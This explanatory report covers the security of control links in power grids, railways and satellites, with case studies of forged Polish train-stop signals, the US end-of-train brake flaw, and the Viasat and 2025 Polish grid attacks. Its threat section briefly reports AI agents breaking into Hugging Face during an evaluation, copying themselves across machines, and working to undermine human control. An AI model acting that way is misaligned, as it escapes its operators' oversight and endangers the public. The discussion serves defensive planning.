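# Securing and testing the command links of national infrastructure against runaway or hostile machines

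## Infrastructure control systems, hostile machines and kinds of exercise

Power grids, water works, railways and satellites run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. Operators are often many kilometres from this equipment. They send it commands over a wire, a radio channel or a satellite, and learn from a return message whether it responded. The channel that carries commands out and status back is a control link. An organisation's command and control is the set of people, rules, computers and links it uses to decide on orders, send them, check them and carry them out.

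Older operational technology (OT) used specialised hardware and had no connection to other networks. According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, cheap Ethernet, internet protocol and wireless devices have been replacing that hardware. The change lets companies access equipment remotely and monitor production from head office, but it also gives outsiders a way in. OT components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office computers, and many lack the memory or computing power for encryption. Operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, so they cannot patch and reboot whenever they want.

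Engineers have long worried that storms, worn parts or human intruders could disrupt these command links. AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps, could also interfere with equipment without anyone ordering them to. Governments prepare for these threats by building better links and running exercises that simulate link failures.

### The path of a command

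Suppose an operator at a grid control centre wants to open a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that disconnects a power line, at a distant substation. The operator selects the breaker on a screen, and the request goes to a control server. This server is the central computer of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which runs widely scattered equipment from one place. The server encodes the request in an industrial protocol and sends it by telephone line, fibre, microwave or satellite. At the substation, a controller, the small industrial computer beside the breaker, receives the message and energises the circuit that opens the breaker. A sensor registers the new position. The server collects that reading the next time it polls the site, which in NIST's examples happens every 5 or every 60 seconds, and the symbol on the operator's screen changes.

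The operator has therefore seen only a report of the breaker's state. If a fault or an intruder alters that report on its way back, the screen can show the breaker as closed when it is open.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. The right-hand column applies the model to the breaker.

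| Level | What belongs there | In the breaker example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | The breaker and its position sensor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller at the substation |
| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA systems, operator screens | The control server and the operator's screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including data archives | The archive that logs the opening |
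| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Office computers that use the log for planning |

The control link in this example runs between levels 1 and 2. Defenders use segmentation, which divides the network into zones with barriers between levels, so that a compromise in one zone does not reach the others. Field sites often have a separate connection for remote diagnosis and repair that bypasses these barriers, so a command can reach the controller without going through the operator's screen.

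Some actions at the substation don't need a command from the centre. A protective relay measures the line and trips the breaker when it detects a short circuit, using local logic, so losing the link does not immediately mean a blackout. The designer has to choose in advance what equipment will do when its link is lost, which is called its lost-link behaviour. It can hold the last setting, carry on under local logic, or move to the least harmful state, which engineers call fail-safe. That state depends on the machine. A train should stop, but a pump that cools a reactor should keep running.

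### Security and dependability

Engineers distinguish dependability from security, though everyday speech treats them as much the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that users are justified in trusting. The paper was written to give several specialities a shared vocabulary. Dependability includes availability, reliability, safety, integrity (no improper alterations) and ease of repair. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, with the condition that only authorised users get the service.

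The same paper distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a corroded contact or a forged message, causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error reaches the outside, the service fails, and a breaker, for example, stays shut when it should open. Many errors never reach the outside. The paper classes an attack as a malicious fault, and an attack from outside does harm only if it can exploit a vulnerability inside the system. Dependability means correct service despite any fault, so it is a wider aim than security, which concerns faults that somebody causes on purpose.

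The difference between accidental faults and deliberate attacks matters because an attacker can look for weak spots. If two radio links each fail for one hour in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will be down together for about one hour in a million, which most operators would accept. But if both radios contain the same software flaw, an attacker who knows of it can disable both at once. NIST therefore warns that redundancy, the standard remedy for ordinary faults in SCADA systems, may not be enough against a malicious attack.

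Security measures can also reduce dependability. Power engineers face a version of this problem with protective relays, although they use the words differently. To them, "security" means that a relay does not trip without cause, and "dependability" means that it trips for every real fault. The entry *reliability of protection* (1995) in Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, combines both in one requirement, to operate when required and not otherwise. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) describes how utilities swing between the two. After a relay misses a fault, engineers make it more sensitive. Some years later it cuts off a healthy line, and they are tempted to undo the change, which would start the cycle again.

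A command link can fail by accepting a forged command or by rejecting a genuine one, perhaps in the emergency the link was built for. Authentication, proof that a command came from an authorised sender and was not altered, guards against forgery. Yet according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most OT networks use neither authentication nor encryption. Anyone who gets onto such a network can send commands that the equipment will carry out.

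Cost and fear of outages explain more of the slow adoption of secure industrial protocols than ignorance does. Secure versions of the common protocols have existed for over two decades, as MeriTalk noted when CISA published a study of the obstacles in February 2026. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water, energy and transport, and found that cost was a main barrier. Upgrading a component for secure communication could cost as much as the component itself had. Operators also worried that security measures could interrupt service. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports their concern that an expired certificate, the digital document that links a key to its sender, could cause equipment to drop critical safety messages. Some protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old processor may be too slow to do the cryptography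 in that time.

These fears concern upkeep and speed more than cryptography itself. A relay has to judge from noisy measurements whether a fault is real, whereas a digital signature separates holders of the right key from everybody else almost perfectly. Genuine commands get lost because somebody forgot to renew a certificate or because the hardware is slow, which makes the conflict easier to resolve than it first appears. CISA recommends putting signatures before encryption, since an expired certificate need not stop operations if the messages remain readable. Designers can also have an expired certificate trigger a loud alarm while the critical process continues. For relays, too, Pond and colleagues argue that modern devices with fast communication between the two ends of a line can improve on both counts at once.

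Some conflict between security and safety remains. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, and CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable". Operators can provide this access through a "break-glass" account, which lets staff bypass the normal checks in a crisis, for a limited time and under strict auditing. An intruder who obtains that account can bypass them too. For each piece of equipment, operators have to decide beforehand whether they would rather risk locking out staff or letting in an intruder, because there will be no time to decide during an emergency.

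### Four threats that can look alike

The most familiar threat is people using AI to attack. A government or criminal group picks the target, and the AI model helps to find flaws, write code or move through a network faster than a human team could. Because people direct the attack, the usual responses to human attackers (attribution, deterrence, arrest) are still somewhat effective.

An AI agent that acts without instruction is a different problem, since there may be nobody to deter. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Not every such incident is a loss of control under the strict definition that Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts from the International AI Safety Report. Under that definition, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is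 either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial cases, in which a system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental ones. In an accidental case, many agents might compete for the same resource faster than people can intervene, without any of them being directed against their operators.

A replicator is a machine or program that makes working copies of itself. The danger comes from its spread, whatever its maker intended. An experiment meant to be harmless can escape and clog a network as a weapon can, and its maker may be unable to recall it. Computer worms with fixed code have spread this way for decades, and AI agents have now copied themselves from machine to machine in laboratory tests.

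Finally, there are ordinary faults. NIST gives the example of a disrupted microwave network that serves a power grid. Operators can no longer see the state of their equipment, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that reaches refineries and water treatment. No adversary is involved, but to the people in the control room the first minutes could look much like sabotage, because a link has gone down and equipment is dropping out.

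These cases are hard to tell apart because operators see the failure first and have to work backwards to the fault, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause. The evidence is often weak, because many OT devices keep hardly any logs, according to CISA, and intruders who use a system's own administrative tools leave traces that resemble routine maintenance. The categories also overlap. For example, a criminal may release an agent that exceeds its orders and copies itself, and a failing radio may hide this activity for an hour.

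The right response still depends on the cause. Pressure on a hostile government will not stop a program that copies itself. Shutting down a whole network to stop an intruder makes matters worse if the real cause is a broken antenna. Measures such as working manual controls and sensible lost-link behaviour help in every case, so they are a good place to start while the cause is uncertain.

### How fast a replicator spreads

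For anything that copies itself, one number decides whether an outbreak grows or dies out. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. It depends on how quickly a copy reproduces and on how long it survives:

R = (new copies per hour) × (hours until removal)

If each copy of a program makes one new copy every two hours, and defenders need six hours on average to find and delete it, then each copy makes an average of R = ½ × 6 = 3 new copies before it is deleted. One copy leads to 3, those to 9, then 27, and the tenth generation has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies. This growth is exponential because every generation multiplies the number by the same factor.

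If the defenders halve their removal time to three hours, R falls to 1.5 and the tenth generation has only about 58 copies, but the outbreak still grows because R is above 1. Cutting removal time to one hour lowers R to 0.5. A thousand copies would then produce 500, then 250, then 125, and with R below 1 the outbreak would fade without anyone having to catch every copy at once.

This arithmetic is a simplification. R is an average, so an outbreak with R above 1 can still die out by chance while it consists of a few copies, and any outbreak slows once it runs out of machines to infect. R also changes as defenders adapt and, in the case of a capable AI agent, as the replicator itself adapts. R does not measure speed, so two programs with the same R can take a week or ten minutes per generation, and ten minutes is too short for a committee to meet in time.

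### What exercises and tests can find out

Agencies need to test their plans before a real outbreak, but they can hardly stage one on a live grid. They use substitutes, each of which leaves out a different part of a real outbreak.

The cheapest kind of exercise is the tabletop, a guided discussion in which officials respond to a scripted crisis. *What is a cyber exercise*, from JAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, describes how a facilitator presents a scenario and asks participants about their roles, coordination and decisions, without anyone deploying equipment. The discussion can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to order a shutdown, or that the emergency phone list is stored on a server that the scenario has taken down. But it cannot test whether the shutdown would work, or whether an operator who promises to have the pumps under manual control within an hour could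 do so.

In a wargame, players make decisions that shape what happens next, often against an opposing team. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes wargames as representations of conflict in which players make decisions and respond to the consequences. Those consequences are either scripted beforehand or decided during play, depending on the design, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page of the US emergency management agency. A game can show a defensive move provoking a reaction that its planners had not considered. It does not yield probabilities, because different players might have acted differently and the results reflect the umpires' assumptions about the technology.

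Wargame designers concede much of this. *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (Gordon, 2023) reports their caution that players' time, knowledge and personal biases limit what a game can teach. It also quotes Becca Wasser, who headed a think tank's gaming lab, on the need to pair game results with further research. GAO notes that the US Defense Department combines wargames with military exercises and modelling. The designers' caution applies especially to games about hostile AI, because if a human plays the machine, the machine's moves reflect what that person believes a machine would do.

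A cyber range is an isolated network of working technology, sometimes including real industrial equipment, on which a red team, the people or systems that play the attacker, runs attacks while others defend. It can show whether the monitoring software detects an intrusion, how long the crew needs to restore a controller, and whether a security product delays commands. However, a range with a few substations does not reproduce the scale of a national grid, with its thousands of owners, forgotten modems and half-documented repairs, and the defenders know that an attack is coming. Success on a range also does not establish that a minister would authorise the same step when it means cutting off a city.

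Other exercises test people in their ordinary jobs. FEMA calls these operations-based exercises, and in them staff actually open communications or mobilise crews. They include simple drills that check one function in one agency. A drill in switching to manual control would answer the question the tabletop left open, at least for that crew on that day.

Hardware tests are narrower still and examine what a given command or fault does to a given machine. The best-known example is the 2007 Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. A generator must be turning in step with the grid before it is connected. If the breaker closes while the two are out of step, the grid pulls the generator sharply towards alignment, which strains the shaft. The experimenters deliberately opened and closed the breaker out of step several times, and the mechanical stress damaged the diesel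 generator. According to the Electric Power Research Institute, the result caused concern across the industry about the safety of critical generating plant.

Aurora showed that the timing of legitimate commands to open and close a breaker was enough on its own to damage a generator. Discussion alone could not have established this. Authentication does not stop a harmful sequence from someone with valid credentials, so part of the protection has to sit beside the generator, in local logic that blocks a badly timed connection regardless of who requests it.

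The test did not measure how easily an outsider could gain control of such a breaker, since the experimenters controlled it from the start. It also could not show how many other generators were exposed or how a control room would react. The result is still useful in other kinds of exercise. For example, a wargame umpire who knows of Aurora can rule that the defenders lose a generator when a breaker is hijacked, rather than just the few minutes until somebody closes the breaker again.

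## Trains stopped by forged radio commands

Polish trains carry a radio that applies the emergency brake when it receives a particular signal, known as radio-stop. In late August 2023, unauthorized people broadcast the signal repeatedly and halted trains in several parts of the country. The radios had no way to check who was sending the signal, so the senders did not have to break into a computer or steal a password. The radio link that works the rear brakes of American freight trains has the same weakness, and the American rail industry has known of it for about two decades.

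### Poland, August 2023

The first large stoppage came near Szczecin, in north-west Poland, on the night of 25 to 26 August. A railway spokesperson cited in CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* said that more than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30 and that traffic resumed at about 02:00, though other reports give a different hour. Passengers were in no danger, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* (2023). After the trains stopped, the senders played the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over the railway's radio. On Sunday 27 August trains stopped again, on the line from Warsaw to Białystok in the east. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100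 trains in at least four regions over the weekend.

Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, that Sunday. They are accused of sending the signal three times in one morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Police found amateur radio equipment at one man's home, and a court ordered both men held for three months, according to a Polish news report republished by TWIAR. Other people were evidently able to send the signal too, because false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions on Tuesday, two days after the arrests, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

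Sabotage was a natural suspicion because the anthem pointed to Russia and Poland is the main route for Western aid to Ukraine, but the anthem is poor evidence, since anyone can play a recording. Notes from Poland reported that a leading Polish cybersecurity website called a prank the most likely explanation. Stanisław Żaryn, a senior security official, urged people to stay calm. Some analysts quoted by Radio Gdańsk would not call it a cyber-attack, since the senders had only used the railway's own frequencies. The dispute matters to police and diplomats, but the railway's engineers have to fix the same vulnerability whoever used it.

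Poland had promised to upgrade its railways by 2025, mostly to encrypted GSM cellular radios, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*. A cellular radio proves its identity to the network with a secret key on its SIM card, so a stranger can't simply join with a walkie-talkie. It is unclear how much of the network had changed over by that date. Even with the new radios installed, a forged signal will still work on any train that responds to the old stop signal.

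### The American brake link

American freight trains used to end in a caboose, a wagon with crew who watched the rear of the train. A small radio device on the last wagon has replaced the caboose. It sends the locomotive a signal showing whether the rear is moving, and in which direction. It reports about every 40 seconds, and immediately if something changes, according to Trains' *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end of train device vulnerability*. The locomotive can also send the device a command to apply the brakes from the rear. This is useful because freight brakes respond to a drop in air pressure, which takes several seconds to travel the length of a long train.

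In July 2025 CISA published *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, an advisory on a weakness in this link (CVE-2025-1727). According to the advisory, the end device checks incoming messages only with a checksum, so an attacker with suitable radio equipment can send it brake commands. These could stop the train suddenly or, worse, make the brakes fail. CISA knew of no attacks that had exploited the weakness.

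The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the rail industry's trade body, first received a report of the problem in 2005, according to Neil Smith, one of two researchers whom CISA credits. Smith found it independently in 2012 and spent years working with a predecessor of CISA to get it fixed. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* describes what followed. In 2016, the *Boston Review* published an article based on Smith's findings, and the AAR called the article inaccurate. Eric Reuter, the other researcher, found the flaw in 2018 and presented it at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Smith reported the flaw again in 2024, which finally led to the advisory.

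Smith says the AAR wanted proof on a real railway and would not accept laboratory results. Nobody could responsibly run that test on a line in use. A closed test track would have removed most of the danger, and the AAR's own research subsidiary ran one in Colorado until 2022. The Aurora generator test had shown in 2007 that such an experiment can settle an argument quickly. Smith says the AAR later declined to act because the devices were "end of life", although they were still in daily use. The AAR did not respond to Cybersecurity Dive, which reported this, so this account of the delay comes mainly from one side.

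A shared protocol was also a technical obstacle to a fix. Several manufacturers build to it, so a company that changed its own devices would leave them unable to communicate with other manufacturers' devices. Siemens, one of those manufacturers, plans no software fix for existing devices and expects only new equipment and protocols to solve the problem. In the meantime, CISA's general advice is to use firewalls and keep control systems off the internet, which does little to stop a command sent by radio.

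Smith and CISA disagree about how serious the danger is. Smith says that equipment costing less than $500 could control a train's brakes from a long distance, cause derailments or shut down the whole national railway. Chris Butera of CISA replied that an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, and that widespread attacks would require many people spread across the country. Butera's argument about scale is persuasive, because a transmitter reaches only the trains within its range. CISA's argument about difficulty is weaker, because its own advisory rates the complexity of an attack as low. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a derailment, but it looks as though a small group could easily stop individual trains, and the Polish case shows how much disruption that can cause.

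Replacement is slow. About 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 end devices need upgrading. In mid-2025 the industry expected to begin in 2026, but the think tank FDD (2025) put the first fixes in 2027. In March 2026 Ondas (2026), the company whose radio protocol the AAR has chosen, expected complete specifications by the end of the year and products in 2027. On that schedule, American railways would still be using the old link at the end of 2026. The dates are more likely to slip than to come early, because Ondas has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic.

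### Why a checksum does not stop forgery

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. Suppose a command is the digits 4, 7 and 2, and the rule is to add them up and attach the last digit of the total. The total is 13, so the sender attaches a 3. If radio noise turns the 7 into a 1, the received digits add up to 7. This doesn't match the 3, so the receiver discards the message. Real checksums use more complex arithmetic and catch far more kinds of damage. They are useful wherever noise could alter a message, including in missile-warning systems.

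A checksum can detect random errors caused by noise, but a forger can calculate the correct one. To send 9, 1 and 5, the forger adds them to get 15 and attaches the last digit, 5. The receiver repeats the sum, gets the same digit and carries out the command. Every manufacturer needs to know the rule to build compatible equipment, and anyone who knows the rule can apply it. A more elaborate checksum would not help, because the forger could calculate that too.

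A train's receiver needs proof of who sent a stop command and when. Press reports on both cases stress the lack of encryption, but encryption alone may not prevent the attack, since somebody could record an encrypted stop command and replay it later without understanding it. Secrecy matters little here because it does no harm if an eavesdropper learns that a train is braking.

### An authenticated command, step by step

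The usual remedy is a message authentication code (MAC). Like a checksum, it is a short number computed from the message, but the computation also uses a secret key:

code = MAC(key, receiver's identity + command + counter)

With a good MAC function, someone without the key cannot work out the code for a new message, even after seeing millions of old messages with their codes. On a brake link, the exchange could work as follows.

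1. Before departure, the crew pairs the locomotive with the end device, and both store the same key, a long random number.
2. To brake, the locomotive takes the command, the identity of the end device and a counter that rises by one with each message. It computes the code from these and transmits everything except the key.
3. The end device computes the code again from the message it received and its own copy of the key. If the two codes differ, it ignores the message.
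4. If they agree, the device checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. It then applies the brakes and stores the new number.
5. The device sends back a report with a code of its own, so that the locomotive can trust the report as well.

The counter in the fourth step is meant to stop replay, in which an attacker records a genuine brake command, code included, and transmits it again later. The code is still correct, but the device refuses the command because the counter is out of date. However, if an attacker jams a genuine command while recording it, the device never receives that counter value and may accept the command when the attacker transmits it later. A timestamp prevents this because the device can reject any command more than a few seconds old, but both ends then need accurate clocks, and the device will reject genuine commands if a clock drifts. The receiver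 can also issue a challenge, a fresh random number that the sender has to include in the code. This needs neither a stored counter nor a clock, but it adds an exchange of messages before the device can act.

The length of the code determines how hard it is to guess. A code of 32 bits has 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible values. Suppose an attacker makes ten guesses a second and the receiver issues a new challenge each time, so that a failed guess rules nothing out. The attacker then needs 4.29 billion tries on average. That is 429 million seconds, or about 13.6 years. (If the challenge stayed the same, the attacker could cross off wrong answers and would need half as long.)

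The figure is an average for one receiver, and the chance of success within the first year is already about 7 per cent. An attacker who could target a thousand receivers at once would expect to get into one after about five days. Ten bad messages a second ought to set off an alarm long before that, provided somebody monitors the link. A receiver could also lock itself after a few failures, but then an attacker could block genuine commands by sending bad ones. A longer code is a better defence, because with 64 bits even an attack on a million receivers, at ten messages a second each, would take about 58,000 years on average to succeed once.

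Keys need more work than codes because devices get stolen and staff leave, so operators have to replace keys regularly. Each pair of devices should have its own key, so that one stolen unit does not expose the fleet. Operators often use a long-term key only to deliver short-lived keys, which protect everyday messages. During a change, the receiver accepts both the old and new keys for a while in case the new one did not arrive. Managing keys is harder for the American brake link because crews pair locomotives with whatever end device is available, sometimes another railway's. Competing companies will therefore have to agree on who issues keys and who can cancel them.

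### Standards for grids and spacecraft

Other industries have long had written standards that answer most of these questions. DNP3, a protocol that many North American power and water utilities use, has an optional extension called Secure Authentication. With this extension, a substation controller that receives a critical command, such as one to open a breaker, replies with a challenge and acts only after the control server returns the correct code. A quicker mode includes the code in the command. The extension also uses long-term keys to deliver temporary ones.

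IEC 62351 is a family of international standards for securing several power-grid protocols. For ordinary network connections, it relies largely on TLS, the technology that protects websites. For the fastest messages inside substations, the 2007 edition called for digital signatures, which typical substation hardware could not compute within the few milliseconds available. The 2020 edition uses message authentication codes, which are much faster. However, the devices in a group share one key, so any device that can check a message could also forge one.

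Space agencies use a similar protocol, Space Data Link Security, published by their joint standards body, the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). It adds an authentication code and a sequence number to the frames that carry commands to a spacecraft, and can also encrypt their contents. A companion standard covers changing keys by radio. Mistakes in that procedure are hard to fix, because no technician can visit a satellite that has stopped accepting commands from the ground.

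Adoption lags far behind the standards, and most OT networks still run without authentication. Exact figures for each standard are hard to find because operators rarely publish their security settings, and products that support authentication often run with it switched off. Each space mission decides whether to use authentication. NASA had no agency-wide requirement to protect command links until 2019.

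### Does an emergency stop need a key?

Railway engineers left radio-stop open to any sender because a missed alarm is much worse than a false one. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, told The Record that the system exists so that any train or post can stop all trains within a small radius. A driver who sees a landslide has a few seconds to warn the train coming the other way. If the system required a valid key and the radio's key had expired, the warning would fail and people might die, whereas a false stop delays trains by some hours.

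This was a good argument when the system was designed and suitable transmitters were less common, but it is weaker now. Frequent false stops are also a safety risk, because drivers and dispatchers who have seen twenty of them may hesitate at the next. In a war, an enemy may want to stop trains.

The argument also fails to distinguish anyone using a railway radio from anyone at all. CERT Polska's description covers any train or signal post, and those use the railway's own radios. The railway can put a cryptographic key in each radio, so drivers press the same button as before and don't need a password. In GSM-R, the railway version of the cellular system, any registered radio can make an emergency call to all the drivers in the area. The standard call alerts drivers, who then brake, so a railway that switches to it may lose the automatic stop unless it adds one.

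A key could still fail at the wrong moment, and designers can reduce that risk by treating commands differently according to the harm they could do. A radio could accept a stop command with an expired key and raise an alarm about the key. If a stop command had no valid code, the radio could slow the train and ask the dispatcher to confirm. A prankster could still cause delays, but smaller ones. An order to release the brakes or proceed should always require a valid code, because a forged order could cause a collision.

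The objection hardly applies to the American link, because only one locomotive should command a given end device and the railway has no public access to protect. A key failure could still stop the rear brakes from responding to radio commands. But crews test the link before departure, which would reveal a bad key, and the driver can still brake from the front.

### Jamming and misuse of valid keys

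Authentication does not stop an attacker from blocking messages. Without a key, an attacker can still jam the radio channel or disable the modems at either end, as happened to European wind farms in 2022. Safety then depends on how the system responds to losing the link. US federal rules, for example, limit a train to 30 miles per hour if its end-of-train link fails on the way. Jamming is more dangerous for a system like radio-stop, whose channel is normally silent, because a driver may not notice that the channel has failed and a genuine stop command would not get through.

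A program with access to valid keys is a harder problem. If an intruder's software or an AI agent takes over the control server, it does not have to guess codes, because the server computes a correct one for every command it sends. Storing the key in a tamper-resistant chip prevents the program from copying it and using it elsewhere, but the program can still use the chip to approve commands for as long as it controls the server.

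Defenders can limit the damage by restricting which commands each key can authorize. A key for reading meters should not open breakers, and a command that would cut off a whole district could require a second code from a separate machine operated by a person. Local logic beside the equipment remains the last check, as in the Aurora case. Operators also need a way to cancel keys that does not depend on the compromised server. If new keys for a hundred substations can be sent only through that server, crews will have to drive to each site and load them by hand.

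## Power plants that lost their control links: Viasat in 2022 and Poland in 2025

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on Viasat's satellite internet service cut a manufacturer off from about 5,800 of its wind turbines. On 29 December 2025, attackers wrecked the equipment Polish grid operators used to control about 30 wind and solar sites. In both cases, the turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity because they did not need a constant link. One Polish heat and power plant did stop a turbine, because the attackers reached the controllers that run the machinery there.

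### The Viasat attack

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband in Europe and the Middle East. Its owner, the American company Viasat, relied on a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat to run the ground network for household customers. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker entered that network through a misconfigured VPN appliance, the gateway that staff use to log in from outside. The attacker then sent genuine management commands to many modems at once, overwriting key data in their memory so that they could no longer join the network. Authentication would not have stopped these commands, because they came from the real management system.

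Most of the affected modems went offline within about 45 minutes. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, later put the number of affected modems at 40,000 to 45,000, out of 110,000 to 120,000 on the network. The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so disconnected modems could not reconnect.

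Enercon, a German manufacturer, used the service to monitor and maintain its turbines. Its statement, published by Evwind, places the 5,800 turbines in central Europe and gives their total power as 11 gigawatts, though press reports often place them all in Germany. The turbines switched to automatic mode, in which each regulates itself, but Enercon could no longer reset them remotely. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output through their own channels, so Germany's cybersecurity office expected no effect on grid stability, as Euronews (2022) reported.

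The turbines had therefore lost a maintenance link, so the case is less alarming than the figure of 11 gigawatts suggests. The harm would have built up slowly. A turbine that stops on a minor fault often needs only a remote reset, but without the link a crew had to drive to it. Suppose each turbine needed a reset every 100 days on average. About 58 would stop each day, and if nobody visited them, nearly a quarter would be stopped after 26 days.

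By 22 March, 26 days after the attack, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines after disruption*. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, it had reconnected 1,217 farms and over 95 per cent of the turbines. Enercon acknowledged in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* that many farms had no backup link, and it connected some of them over the mobile phone network instead.

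Viasat maintained that a factory reset could restore the modems, but it found replacing them quicker and had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by 30 March. Colaluca said in The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* that the company had not known a large wind farm depended on its service. A supplier can give power plants priority for repairs only if it knows which customers run them.

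### The attack on Polish wind and solar sites

The attackers in Poland targeted the unstaffed substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid. A controller called a remote terminal unit (RTU) supervises each site, reports to the grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes damage to several kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | What the attackers did | Weakness they used |
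|---|---|---|
| RTUs made by Hitachi | Loaded corrupted firmware, which made the units restart endlessly | Default login |
| RTUs made by Mikronika | Deleted the system's files | Default login |
| Protective relays, in two cases | Deleted files the relays need to run | Default account that the maker's instructions would have disabled |
| Local operator screens | Ran a program that destroys data | Default password set at installation |
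| Converters between serial lines and the network | Reset them, then changed the password and address to slow repairs | Default login |

Once the RTUs failed, grid operators could not monitor or control the sites. Output continued because the RTU supervises the substation and does not run the turbines or panels. The loss of the two relays could have been more serious, since a relay that has shut down cannot cut off a short circuit, but no short circuit occurred that day.

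The attackers got in through a combined firewall and VPN gateway at each site, which was reachable from the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. Some of these gateways had had known flaws for long periods. CERT Polska also learned that companies in the sector commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may give access to all of them. Newer Hitachi firmware could check the digital signature of an update, but nobody had turned the check on. Turning it on might not have stopped the attackers, because a flaw let attackers bypass the check until a later version fixed it.

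Better passwords clearly made a difference. Where an operator screen had a different administrator password, the attackers tried and failed to break in, and left the machine undamaged. The attack inside the substations was at least partly automated. It went through devices in order of network address and stopped in a network segment when it failed on one device. An AI agent would probably have gone on to the next device, so defenders should not count on one strong device protecting its neighbours. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written part of the data-destroying script that the same attackers used against a manufacturing company that day.

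At a large heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to destroy data across the internal network. Their program started on more than 100 machines before security software stopped it. The software had planted decoy files and raised an alarm when the program began to alter them.

Investigators disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers largely matched those of a group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The security firm Dragos, which helped with the response, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, ELECTRUM, in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. Dragos sees overlaps between ELECTRUM and the Russian hackers known as Sandworm.

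### The plant that did stop

A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, fared worse. Its steam turbine and water treatment system shut down at around 7:00 the same morning. Contractors were doing maintenance, and the plant's owner at first thought they had caused the shutdown by mistake. It notified CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others. After more than three months of work, it published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* in August 2026.

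The attackers reached the heat plant through a mobile router at a wind farm. Substations commonly have such a router, often as the backup link, which connects them to a private mobile network run by the grid operator. After taking over the router, the attackers searched the network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. The network let any device on it contact any other, although each only needed to reach the grid operator. According to CERT Polska, this was the first known attack to use such a network as a way in, and networks in Poland commonly let devices contact each other like this.

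The attackers used that controller to explore the plant for a week. They then stopped the plant's main controllers and set passwords to keep the staff from restarting them. The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the control logic. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

### What equipment does when the link goes silent

A controller has to detect that its link has failed before it can respond. It can't reliably infer this from silence alone, because the operator may have no commands to send. Engineers therefore have the control centre send a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. Each heartbeat restarts a timer in the controller. If the timer runs out, the controller treats the link as lost.

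A shorter timer speeds up the response but causes more false alarms. Suppose the centre sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and noise destroys one in a hundred. A controller that reacted to every missing heartbeat would react about 86 times a day. If it waited for three in a row to go missing, false alarms would fall to about one every four months, and it would still notice a real failure in about half a minute. This assumes noise hits each message independently. A storm that blocked the radio for a full minute would still set off the alarm.

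Each kind of lost-link behaviour suits some conditions and is dangerous in others.

| Lost-link behaviour | Where it works well | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | Short gaps in steady conditions | Conditions change. A pump keeps filling a tank that is already full |
| Go to a safe default | Machines that can stop without harm, such as most trains | People need the output, or many machines stop together |
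| Hand over to local control | Machines that can measure what they need on the spot | The local logic lacks information about the wider system, or an intruder has reached it |

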